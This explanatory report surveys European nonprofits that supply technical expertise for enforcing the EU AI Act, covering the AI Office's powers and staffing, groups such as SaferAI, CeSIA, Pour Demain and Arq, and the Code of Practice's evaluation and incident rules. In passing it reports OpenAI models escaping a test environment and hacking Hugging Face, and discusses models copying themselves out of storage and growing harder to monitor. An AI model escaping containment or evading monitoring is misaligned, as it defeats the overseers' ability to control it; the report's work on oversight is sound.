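# European nonprofits and research groups that employ technical AI governance staff

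## Why does EU AI law need technical help from outside government?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices came first, duties for the companies behind large AI models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, created in 2024, handles enforcement. A small group of nonprofits has formed around the office, and their staff, who trained in machine learning, engineering or risk management, help write and apply the rules. The group includes SaferAI, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), Pour Demain Europe, the Centre for Future Generations, and Arq, a foundation that took over the Centre's advanced AI work in 2026.

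These people do technical AI governance, the technical work that makes it possible to write, check and enforce rules for AI, such as risk models, evaluations and standards. Under the Act, for example, the maker of a very capable model must assess "systemic risk". Suppose the concern is that the model will help criminals break into hospital networks. Someone first has to write a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen, with its probability and size where these can be estimated. The risk model should specify which criminals are involved and which step of the attack they cannot manage today. If that step is exploiting software flaws, an engineer can build an evaluation (a test of what the model can do or tends to do) around it, using 100 practice networks, a fixed set of tools and a fixed number of attempts. Someone then has to set a threshold, say 50 break-ins out of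 100, above which the company must add safeguards before release. The reason for choosing 50 over 20 or 80 has to come from the risk model.

Suppose the AI breaks into 40 of 100 networks, fails on 35 and refuses to try on the other 25 (the numbers are invented). If refusals count as failures, the score is 40%, which is under the threshold. The score is over the threshold if refusals count as successes (65%) or if the tester excludes them (40 out of 75, or 53%). The legal result depends on a scoring rule that few lawyers would think to ask about.

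OpenAI had to make this choice for its model GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena (2026) recounts in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the company counted refusals as successes, on the view that a model that declines may well be capable. She finds the choice defensible but objects that OpenAI's published test report does not identify it as a judgement about which error is worse. That seems right, though testers could solve part of the problem by running the same exercises on a version of the model without the refusal training, if the company will provide one. A regulator needs somebody on hand who knows that such versions exist.

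### What the companies must do

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model. Every provider of such a model must document certain information for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties are mostly paperwork, so a competent compliance department can meet them and a competent lawyer can check most of the result.

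The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. The Commission's examples are cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, harmful manipulation of people, and damage to their fundamental rights. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and intrusion.

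Article 55 refers to protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art", but it doesn't list any tests or set a pass mark. Legislators had little choice, because the field changes every few months and any test they had written into the law in 2024 would be outdated by now. Someone else therefore has to decide what the duty requires in practice, and so far the companies themselves have done much of this.

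### What the AI Office can do to them

Three articles give the AI Office its main powers over these providers. Under Article 91, the Office can request documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself and obtain access to the model to do so. Under Article 93, it can request corrective measures, up to withdrawal of the model from the EU market. Providers can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin.

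The AI Office needs technical judgement to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. An official who requests test results under Article 91 has to recognise when the answer is inadequate. An Article 92 evaluation needs people who can build and run it. If the Office asks a company to fix a problem under Article 93, it must be able to tell whether the fix works.

The Office has begun by requesting information, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Before that it had relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies about compliance, which it expected to continue and intensify, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. By November the Commission was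 asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about a series of safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

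More staff would not solve every enforcement problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It was unclear how the Act applied to the breach, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports this point, citing a New York Times investigation. Engineers cannot close a gap in the law's scope, but they can explain to legislators why it matters.

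### How outside expertise gets in

Outsiders can contribute to this system through three main channels, and the legal weight of their work varies considerably by channel.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document from 2025 that tells providers of general-purpose models how they can show compliance with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and nonprofits. As of mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Martino Lena writes that signing creates a presumption of compliance. That overstates it. Under Articles 53 and 55 a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and a provider that stays out must show the Commission some other adequate means. So the Code is a recognised route with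 no guarantee at the end of it. In practice it matters more than "voluntary" suggests, because a company that declines it has to invent its own route and defend it. (It is also a different document from the 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content, which has more than 180 signatories.)

Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that standards bodies write at the Commission's request, carry more weight. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, as far as the standard covers the relevant duty. Following a standard is voluntary, but an authority that wants to act against a company that did so must overcome that presumption. The timing of standards also affects when the law applies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems (those in sensitive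 uses such as hiring or medical devices) until as late as December 2027, depending on how ready the standards were, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The final dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

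The remaining channel for outside help is contracts and advisory bodies. The AI Office buys evaluation work from outside teams, and Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A contractor's report gains legal force only when the Commission bases a decision on it, such as a fine or an order to reduce a risk. The company's lawyers can then challenge the quality of the contractor's method.

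The Scientific Panel is the more technical of the advisory bodies. According to CAIS (2026), its 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and national authorities on systemic risk, model classification, evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance. CAIS here is the American Center for AI Safety, which is unrelated to the French one and has a researcher on the Panel. The Commission selects the members, who under Article 68 of the Act must have current scientific or technical expertise and be independent of AI providers. Their advice does not bind the Office, but the Panel has one formal power. Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, which can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. The Panel first met only shortly before enforcement began.

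Members of the Advisory Forum represent interests as well as contributing expertise. Under Article 67, the Commission appoints people with recognised AI expertise from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, and must balance commercial and non-commercial members. A few public and standards bodies hold permanent seats. The Forum gives advice but cannot issue alerts as the Panel can. Uuk reports that at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected two co-chairs for two years, with Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe representing non-commercial members and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata representing commercial ones. A Forum seat lets a small nonprofit present its views, but one of its researchers would be closer to decisions about models by serving on the Panel in a personal capacity.

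### How many technical staff the AI Office has

The published staff figures for the European Commission's AI Office count different things, and none counts only technical staff. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Some time before August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The newest figure, published by the New York Times on 27 September, is "only about 40 people" in the safety unit, according to Uuk's summary.

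The gap between 36 and 40 hardly matters and could come from vacancies, seconded staff or rounding. If "most" of roughly 40 people are technical, the safety unit has between 21 and 40 technical staff, probably towards the upper end. Other units also have some technologists. Politis puts the combined staff of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71, but that includes lawyers and administrators.

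The AI Office is supposed to gain more staff. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026), a call that closed on 8 September, estimated about 40 contract posts in 2027 across the same two units. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that the Office was expanding by 38 people. These are very likely the same posts, so adding the two numbers would probably count them twice. The posts depend on the 2027 budget, first contracts last one year and can be extended to six at most, and an unstated share will go to lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any results, so these recruits cannot yet be counted as part of the Office's staff.

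The description of the technical posts shows what expertise the Office thinks it lacks. Recruits would build tools and benchmarks for systemic risks, run evaluations and investigate possible infringements. The Commission lists ten kinds of specialist it would hire, including people who secure model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), chip experts and forecasters. A few dozen people, some of them lawyers, would probably struggle to cover that list in depth while also handling every major developer in the world.

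Hiring them has been slow. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that the salaries on offer were about $55,000 to $120,000, with low tax as a benefit, while packages at the leading AI companies were worth seven figures. Recruits must be EU citizens. Hiring procedures took months, and some candidates found other jobs while they waited. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the job was still vacant the following autumn, and the Commission did not announce Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford for the role until summer 2026.

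The EU's AI Office has fewer engineers than Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the AI Office has a law to enforce and the institute does not. The institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It also started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures Transformer cites from the Centre for Future Generations.

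How many staff would be enough is a matter of opinion, and several estimates come from the nonprofits themselves. According to Lawfare, Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Eight think tanks have since recommended the same number to the Commission in an open letter, if the Czech site AI Founders is right in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). These groups have an interest in the subject seeming important. But Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, had asked for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone, and by an earlier date. Those two units will have about 111 staff if the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves.

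AI companies test their own models and report the results. In November 2026, the nonprofits CeSIA, Pour Demain and The Future Society wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They asked for the public capacity to verify these declarations, for instance on computing power and evaluation results. Until that capacity exists, nonprofits try to supply some of it with draft risk models, tests and comments on standards. Hiring is easier for them because the Commission's pay scales and citizenship rule do not apply, but qualified people are scarce. According to Lawfare, there are fewer independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models than there are staff in the AI Office's own small unit.

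## Which organisations do this work, and how do they differ?

Engineers do quite different work at each of the nonprofits around the AI Office, even though most of these groups are small, comment on the same laws and sign some of the same letters. An engineer at SaferAI might draft part of a European standard. One at CeSIA might split the week between teaching and testing the filters meant to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers. At Arq or the Centre for Future Generations, an engineer would mostly supply numbers and technical judgement for policy reports.

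| Organisation | Base | What a technical employee would mainly produce | Technical share of its AI work (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | France | Risk models and standards text | More than half |
| CeSIA | Paris | Tests of safeguards, teaching material | Perhaps a third |
| Pour Demain Europe | Brussels and Switzerland | Policy analysis on testing, access and standards | Up to half |
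| Arq | Brussels | Policy analysis and scenarios | A small part |
| Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | Policy analysis | A small part |
| KIRA Center | Berlin | Policy analysis | A small part |
| Future of Life Institute, EU team | Brussels | Public advocacy and legal analysis | Very little |
| Apollo Research | Britain | Tests of models | Nearly all |

The estimates are rough because they are based on job titles, job adverts and project lists. They also depend on what counts as technical work. Someone who reads a company's test report closely enough to find a questionable scoring rule is doing technical work, even if the result is a two-page brief.

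### SaferAI: risk models and standards

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Its founder, Siméon Campos, was executive director when an older project page on Manifund, a charitable grants platform, went online. He has since moved to the board, according to his OECD profile, and Henry Papadatos is now managing director.

Its staff want AI companies to handle risk more as older industries do. Before an aircraft maker can sell a plane, it has to meet a level of risk set beforehand and show an outside authority how it did so. AI companies mostly write their own safety frameworks, which set out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if a test goes badly. Henry Papadatos is developing a risk management framework to narrow this gap, according to his OECD profile.

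SaferAI has four streams of work, according to the notice for *Inside SaferAI*, an online event from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. In one, staff build risk models for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over AI. In another, they advise leading AI companies on putting their safety frameworks into practice. SaferAI also publishes ratings of how well the main developers manage risk.

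A technical employee on the modelling side would work on questions like those in the hospital example, estimating how much more likely the model's help makes each step of an attack. Many of these estimates will be wrong, but critics can dispute each one separately, which they can't do with a general statement that a model is "low risk".

The standards work is closer to legal drafting. James Gealy, who leads it, also co-leads the project for a European standard on AI risk management, according to the AI Standards Hub page *James Gealy*. The project belongs to JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Gealy also edits an international technical specification on benchmarking large language models and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave). Campos is a technical expert in both the European and the international process. This is a lot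 of standards work for an organisation of this size, and few of the groups in the table seem to do any drafting of this kind.

SaferAI also does policy work, led by Chloé Touzet. Her job is to get policymakers in France, the rest of Europe and beyond to promote suitable risk management for general-purpose models, according to the OECD's profile *Chloé Touzet*. Malcolm Murray, the head of research, spends part of his job advising developers, governments and think tanks, giving them policy recommendations and risk assessment tools, according to TRENDS's *Malcolm Murray*.

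One organisation publicly rates AI companies, advises some of the leading ones, and helps write a standard on the same subject as its ratings. There is a good case for combining these roles, because advisers learn how companies make decisions, and a standard that ignored this would be useless. But the organisation also has some reason to go easy on the companies it advises, so readers of its ratings would want to know which companies those are.

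### CeSIA: testing, teaching and campaigning

CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) opened in Paris in May 2024. EffiSciences, a student-led French group that ran training courses on responsible AI, founded the centre, according to CeSIA's fundraising page on Manifund. Campos of SaferAI co-founded EffiSciences, so SaferAI and CeSIA share an origin, but different people run them. CeSIA's co-founders include Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the executive director, and Alexandre Variengien, the head of research.

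CeSIA's best-known technical project is BELLS, which Variengien leads. Companies often place a separate program between the user and the model to block questions and answers that look dangerous. Testing the model alone doesn't measure how well this filter works, and a company could report a dangerous model as safe because of a filter that nobody outside has tried to get past. In *Announcing CeSIA*, the organisation's staff explained that they had set out to build benchmarks for such safeguards, and called their framework the first of its kind. The OECD's profile *Alexandre Variengien* describes the project as third-party evaluation that connects technical research with governance.

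That is useful to a regulator because providers have to reduce systemic risks as well as measure them, and a filter is one of the cheapest ways to claim a reduction.

Some of the work is teaching. Segerie teaches a course on AI safety at the École Normale Supérieure, an elite Paris university, and CeSIA has been turning the course into a textbook, according to the OECD's profile *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*. He also founded ML4Good, a training programme in technical AI safety and governance which organisers have repeated more than 20 times around the world. Teaching contributes to standards indirectly, by increasing the number of people who could write them.

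CeSIA's remaining work is policy and outreach. Its launch announcement mentions advice to the French government on a national AI evaluation laboratory, contributions to the Code of Practice, and a Paris symposium with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The staff also advised French YouTubers, one of whose videos reached three million views.

Segerie later initiated the biggest campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which calls for international limits that AI systems and the people who build or use them must not cross. According to his CV (*CV Segerie 2026*), twelve Nobel laureates endorsed it, and its supporters presented it at the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

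Endorsements and UN appearances show that the idea has prominent support, but technical staff would be needed to work out what a red line would mean in practice. A petition backed by twelve Nobel laureates contains very little of this work, though a campaign can start it. Suppose governments agreed to ban AI systems that copy themselves to other computers without permission. Somebody would have to decide whether a failed attempt counts, and whether the ban covers a model that copies itself only after a tester has told it to. They would also need a sealed network for the test and enough access to the model to run it properly.

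CeSIA's fundraising page already described the centre's main mission as shaping public and policy discussion, and listed advocacy ahead of research. Since then, its advocacy has changed mostly in scale, from French video channels to the United Nations. The centre still does some technical work, as Segerie also describes himself as an official evaluator for the Code of Practice on harmful manipulation. But with a team of seven, a large international campaign must take time from other work, and an engineer who wants to run tests full-time should ask how much of the job is technical before accepting it.

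### The Centre for Future Generations and its "CERN for AI"

The Centre for Future Generations covers more subjects than the other groups. Besides AI, it works on biotechnology, devices that read or stimulate the brain, and proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It had the equivalent of about 35 full-time staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and only some of them worked on AI. It is a Dutch foundation (*stichting*) with its office in Brussels. Thomas Lingard, formerly head of sustainability at Unilever, became chief executive in March 2025.

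The Centre for Future Generations' best-known AI proposal is a "CERN for AI". European states jointly fund CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because its machines are too expensive for most of them to build alone. The argument for an AI equivalent is that training the most capable models takes more money and computing power than any European university has, and that a shared public laboratory could pool both. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, suggested the idea in 2024. The Centre then published two reports on it. The second, *Building CERN for AI* (January 2025), put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years.

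The blueprint is mostly about how to run such a laboratory. It builds on the model of the American research agency ARPA, which Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had recommended for Europe. In an ARPA-type body, a programme manager gets a budget, a goal and a few years, and can drop a failing project without asking a large committee. The Centre's team adapted this model to AI by adding provisions for safety, transparency and democratic accountability. *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' full report, credits Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at the British research agency ARIA, among others.

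An engineer's technical work on a project like this is to estimate how many chips the laboratory needs, what they and their electricity will cost, and how soon the chips will be out of date. Such a laboratory could also train the specialists the AI Office has trouble finding, although at first it would compete with the Office for them.

The Centre says its report helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda. That is hard to check, and von der Leyen had raised the idea before the Centre wrote either report. It might be fairer to say that the Centre developed her slogan into a proposal with a budget and an organisational plan, which is still useful.

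The Commission's later plans for AI in science, called RAISE, look rather different from the blueprint. In its press release *The RAISE trilemma*, the Centre for Future Generations warned that without focus the initiative could end up as "everything and nothing at once". It wanted an independent institution with a central hub for basic AI research and a network of programmes around Europe. In October 2026 the Commission launched a RAISE pledging scheme, in which companies and foundations offer researchers models, computing capacity, software licences and data, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to pledge. The scheme supplements public research money and is only part of the Commission's plan, but it does not create a laboratory that could do without these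 companies' tools.

The Centre's other main AI product in 2025 was *Advanced AI: possible futures*, a set of five interactive scenarios of how AI could change society. According to the Centre, the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report later referred to some of the scenarios' ideas about jobs. This is modest evidence of influence, but outsiders can check the reference.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* makes wide-ranging recommendations to governments, including a high-security data centre under European control, a map of who depends on whom in the semiconductor trade, and research on making openly released models harder to misuse. An engineer could judge whether each is feasible, but few of them would become a test or a clause in a standard.

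### The move to Arq

In 2026 the board of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) moved the Centre's advanced AI portfolio into Arq, a new foundation that is financially and operationally independent of the Centre. Arq is led by Max Reddel, who previously directed the Centre's AI programme. The board's stated reason, according to *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, was that the field moves too fast to share an organisation with other subjects. Arq is meant to continue the existing work and expand into the readiness of public institutions and the resilience of society.

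At least two of Reddel's former colleagues now hold senior posts at Arq, with Daan Juijn as director of research and Alex Petropoulos as chief of staff, according to Europe 2031's *About* (2026). Both are among the eight people on an earlier team page, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI*, which lists Juijn's field as "computational governance" and Petropoulos as a policy analyst. Most of the other titles on that page were for general or policy research, so Arq has inherited a team that leans towards policy.

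It is less clear what AI work the Centre kept. It promised to continue working on AI along with its other technologies, and its annual report, published in July 2026 when Arq was already active, still lists advanced AI as one of four programmes. The report describes work on how much an AI system should decide for itself, for example about welfare payments or military targets, and who should check it. It also describes the Enforcement Tracker, which collects evidence on how the EU applies its digital laws, including the AI Act and the data protection regulation GDPR. Since the board moved the "current" portfolio to Arq, these two subjects are the best guess at what remained. The tracker could become quite useful now that the AI Office has started sending formal requests, but maintaining it requires lawyers and data analysts more than machine-learning engineers.

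The most visible work by Arq's staff so far is *Europe 2031*, an 18,000-word scenario published on 11 June 2026. It follows a Commission official who cannot persuade her superiors to take AI seriously while Europe becomes dependent on American computing power and Chinese robots. Juijn and Petropoulos wrote it in a personal capacity with five others, including a venture capital investor and a Google DeepMind researcher, who also took part in a personal capacity. Arq paid for things like the scenario's website and translation. TechDefused's *Europe 2031 scenario goes viral and refocuses debate on EU AI sovereignty* presents the scenario as an Arq publication, which isn't quite right.

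In a scenario, as in a risk model, each step has to follow from the one before. A risk model also gives probabilities where it can, so a reader can see which steps the argument depends on most. The *Europe 2031* team did not intend their story as a prediction, and they said openly that they chose fiction to make people feel the problem. The story seems to have attracted attention, but it gives an official much less to calculate with than a risk model does.

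The policy proposals are more specific, and they mark a change of tone from the CERN for AI blueprint. Juijn still wants the EU to fund some ambitious research. But in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), he says he thinks Europe should assume that "by default, we have lost that competition" with the leading language models. He would rather Europe invest in energy, chips, data centres and robotics, and let American cloud companies build data centres in Europe in return for guaranteed access. The scale of American spending helps explain the shift. Juijn estimates that the large American cloud companies spend about €200 billion a quarter on AI data centres, a rate that would use up the entire three-year budget of the CERN for AI in about two weeks.

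Juijn also argues that the AI Act works because American providers do not want to lose European customers. He expects computing power to become very scarce over the next few years. If it does, providers will be able to sell everything they have elsewhere, and losing Europe will matter less to them. Better tests and standards would then not help much, because a company could leave instead of complying.

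The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on a forecast. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the Code of Practice in 2025, which suggests that they valued the European market then. Scarcity would have to be severe enough to make a company abandon existing customers, which is a bigger step than serving new ones slowly. How severe it will be depends partly on chip production and electricity, and engineering questions like these are probably the best reason for Arq to employ technical people.

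### Pour Demain Europe: research in support of policy

Pour Demain Europe works in Brussels and Switzerland. It is part of a wider organisation, Pour Demain, which has its own board, and it has been building a separate leadership. In August 2026 it had a director of AI policy and was advertising for a managing director to take it from 5 staff to more than 10, according to Pour Demain Europe's *Managing Director* (2026). An AI expert in the post would lead on strategy, while a general manager would leave most of it to the director of AI policy, so the appointment may well determine how technical the organisation becomes.

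Pour Demain Europe's work has two tracks, described in its *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety* (2026). People on the policy track live in Brussels, meet officials from the AI Office and Parliament, and write briefs, position papers and replies to consultations. People on the research track can live elsewhere and travel to Brussels. They work on access for evaluators, AI standards, the reporting of serious incidents, and ways to verify what companies declare, and they turn their findings into something policymakers can use.

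The most distinctive of these subjects is what Pour Demain calls "glass-box" evaluation. In an ordinary black-box test, the tester sends questions to a model and reads the answers. If the model refuses a task, she may not be able to tell whether it was capable of the task. Testing a version without refusal training would settle this, but she has no access to one. Pour Demain has developed a framework for giving outside testers more access of this kind. Regulators can use it to decide what to ask for, but someone else still has to run the tests.

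In its advert for the research track, the organisation describes the job as developing the foundations "behind our policy positions". A researcher whose task is to support a position has less freedom to conclude that it is wrong than one who starts with an open question. The organisation seems aware of this problem, because it also asks researchers in the advert to keep those positions in line with the state of the field. A candidate could ask at interview for an example of a position that changed because of research.

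Pour Demain says its advocacy contributed to the AI Office's call for about 40 new posts. The call did follow the group's report on the Office's staffing needs, but the Commission could have seen for itself that its safety unit was small, and almost any organisation in the debate could say it contributed. In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, the group works with parliament and the federal administration and has helped to shape the agenda for the Swiss AI Summit in 2027.

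### Other groups in the same debates

The KIRA Center is a think tank in Berlin. Philip Fox, who leads its work on European AI policy, co-wrote the scenario *Europe 2031* and the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risks. In September 2026, he and others followed the scenario with a "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe", an action plan for the EU and its member states, and he discussed it at a workshop that month, according to AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026). Writing the safety report requires close reading of technical research, but KIRA's contribution to EU policy appears to be mainly analysis.

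The Future Society was the third signatory of the November 2026 letter on verification, with CeSIA and Pour Demain. This suggests that it belongs with the groups that argue for better testing, though it may also do technical work.

The Future of Life Institute is an American organisation with a policy team for the EU. It gives its European priorities as the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. Its advert for an *EU Policy Advocate/Lead* describes a job supporting enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI, "especially through legal research", explaining the AI Office's output to people outside Brussels, and building relations with other civil society groups. The institute wants experience of EU politics and does not list machine learning among the required qualifications, so the job would probably not suit an engineer. But its newsletter on the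 AI Act is useful to technical staff elsewhere, who need to know what the Commission is about to ask for.

Apollo Research is a British safety lab that mainly studies how advanced models behave, including whether they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Most people on its published staff list have the title "member of technical staff", and an AI policy researcher works alongside them. A policy researcher at such a lab can ask the person who ran a test what it measured and how it might mislead, whereas one at a think tank usually has to write to another organisation and may not get a reply.

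## How did they contribute to the Code of Practice and its enforcement?

Thirteen experts wrote the Code of Practice, and almost everyone at these nonprofits could only work on it from outside, by commenting on drafts and trying to persuade the experts. Pour Demain Europe makes the most specific claims about what it achieved this way. The final text includes several things it asked for, but it is much harder to show that they were included because of its requests.

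### How the drafting worked

The Commission appointed the thirteen in autumn 2024 as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the rules for models with systemic risk, covering how to assess the risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and who inside a company is responsible for them. Companies, universities and civil society groups could apply to take part. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) gives the number of stakeholders as nearly 1,000. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* gives nearly 400 organisations, so the larger number probably counts individuals.

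The chairs wrote the Code in rounds, revising each draft after participants commented in writing and in meetings. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) drew on nearly 430 consultation submissions for the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in November 2024. They acknowledged that the draft was light on detail, partly for lack of time, and included boxes of open questions throughout, which participants had about two weeks to answer. The second draft followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission, and the third in March 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the final version to 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

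The Code became harder to enforce when the chairs dropped the key performance indicators they had planned in the first draft. The indicators were meant to show both companies and the AI Office what would satisfy each measure. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs tightened the reporting duties instead and told participants not to expect the indicators back. The final text relies heavily on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which people can interpret differently in good faith.

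None of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked for SaferAI, CeSIA, Pour Demain or the Centre for Future Generations. The KIRA Center had the closest link. Its founder, Daniel Privitera, was a vice-chair of the group on technical measures, and Anka Reuel of Stanford University, a vice-chair of the governance group, appears to have been one of its founding members. The chairs call themselves independent experts in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, and they did not represent their employers. However, vice-chairs could write text into the drafts directly, while outside contributors could only suggest it.

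### Access for outside evaluators

The Code's provision on access for outside evaluators is the easiest to trace because Pour Demain made a written proposal during the drafting. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), Alejandro Tlaie, an independent researcher, and Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain compared ordinary black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They wanted the Code to explicitly endorse deeper access.

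They describe several levels of access between seeing only a model's answers and having full access to it. A tester might get the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it works, and look for signs of something the model leaves out of its answers. With gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the input or the network changes slightly, she could search for a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave. At a further level, she could run any procedure on the model without holding a copy of it.

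The chairs' first draft had much less on this. It committed companies to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" but left open what the testers would get to see and how the depth of their access should depend on the risk.

The chairs' July 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to give evaluators adequate access to their models. Where appropriate, that includes activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind each choice of word) and the model's written reasoning. It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one without refusal training. Evaluators must also have enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators get the same terms as the company's own team, and the company may not store or analyse what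 they type into the model without their permission.

So Pour Demain got most of what it wanted on access. It also got the version without refusal training, which Tlaie and Farrell had not asked for.

Companies can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one they have already assessed as safe, or if they search early (for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days) and find nobody qualified. Because so few qualified evaluators exist, the exception for a failed search could apply often. A company that uses this exception has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it makes that judgement itself.

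The changes in the final text are hard to credit to Pour Demain's paper, because the chairs had raised depth of access four months before it came out. Tlaie and Farrell also built on other people's work. They cite a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others, whose title states that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, and a report on external assessments by Amin Oueslati of The Future Society. Casper and Oueslati both commented on the manuscript. Another paper Tlaie and Farrell cite, on who should develop which evaluations, has Oueslati and Reuel among its many authors, so at least one vice-chair, Reuel, already knew the subject from her own research.

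So many people made similar arguments that the final wording could have come from any of them, or from several. A distinctive phrase that appeared in Pour Demain's submission before it appeared in a draft would be better evidence, as would a chair's account of where the wording came from. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) recommends that the AI Office and the chairs publish a report on how they designed the Code. Such a report might settle some of these claims.

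My best guess is that the paper's contribution was its treatment of security, which takes up about half of it. Companies can object that deeper access would expose their models to theft, and drafters who want to keep the provision need an answer. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that the industry pushed back on external evaluation, though less than on copyright. The provision survived, presumably because someone defended it reasonably well.

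### Reporting serious incidents

Pour Demain also says it shaped the rules on serious incidents. In the first draft, the chairs repeated the AI Act's requirement to report incidents "without undue delay", gave no number of days, and asked participants what should count as a serious incident. The final text sets four deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. Three match deadlines that Article 73 of the Act already set for high-risk AI systems.

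| What happened | Deadline in the Code | Deadline in Article 73 of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

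The five-day deadline covers cyberattacks and also a model copying itself out of the company's storage, which legislators probably didn't have in mind when they wrote Article 73. The deadline would seem to apply when a model hacks another company, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, provided the rules cover testing before release.

The drafters also added procedures for reporting incidents. A company's first report must describe the chain of events and what the company is doing about it. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

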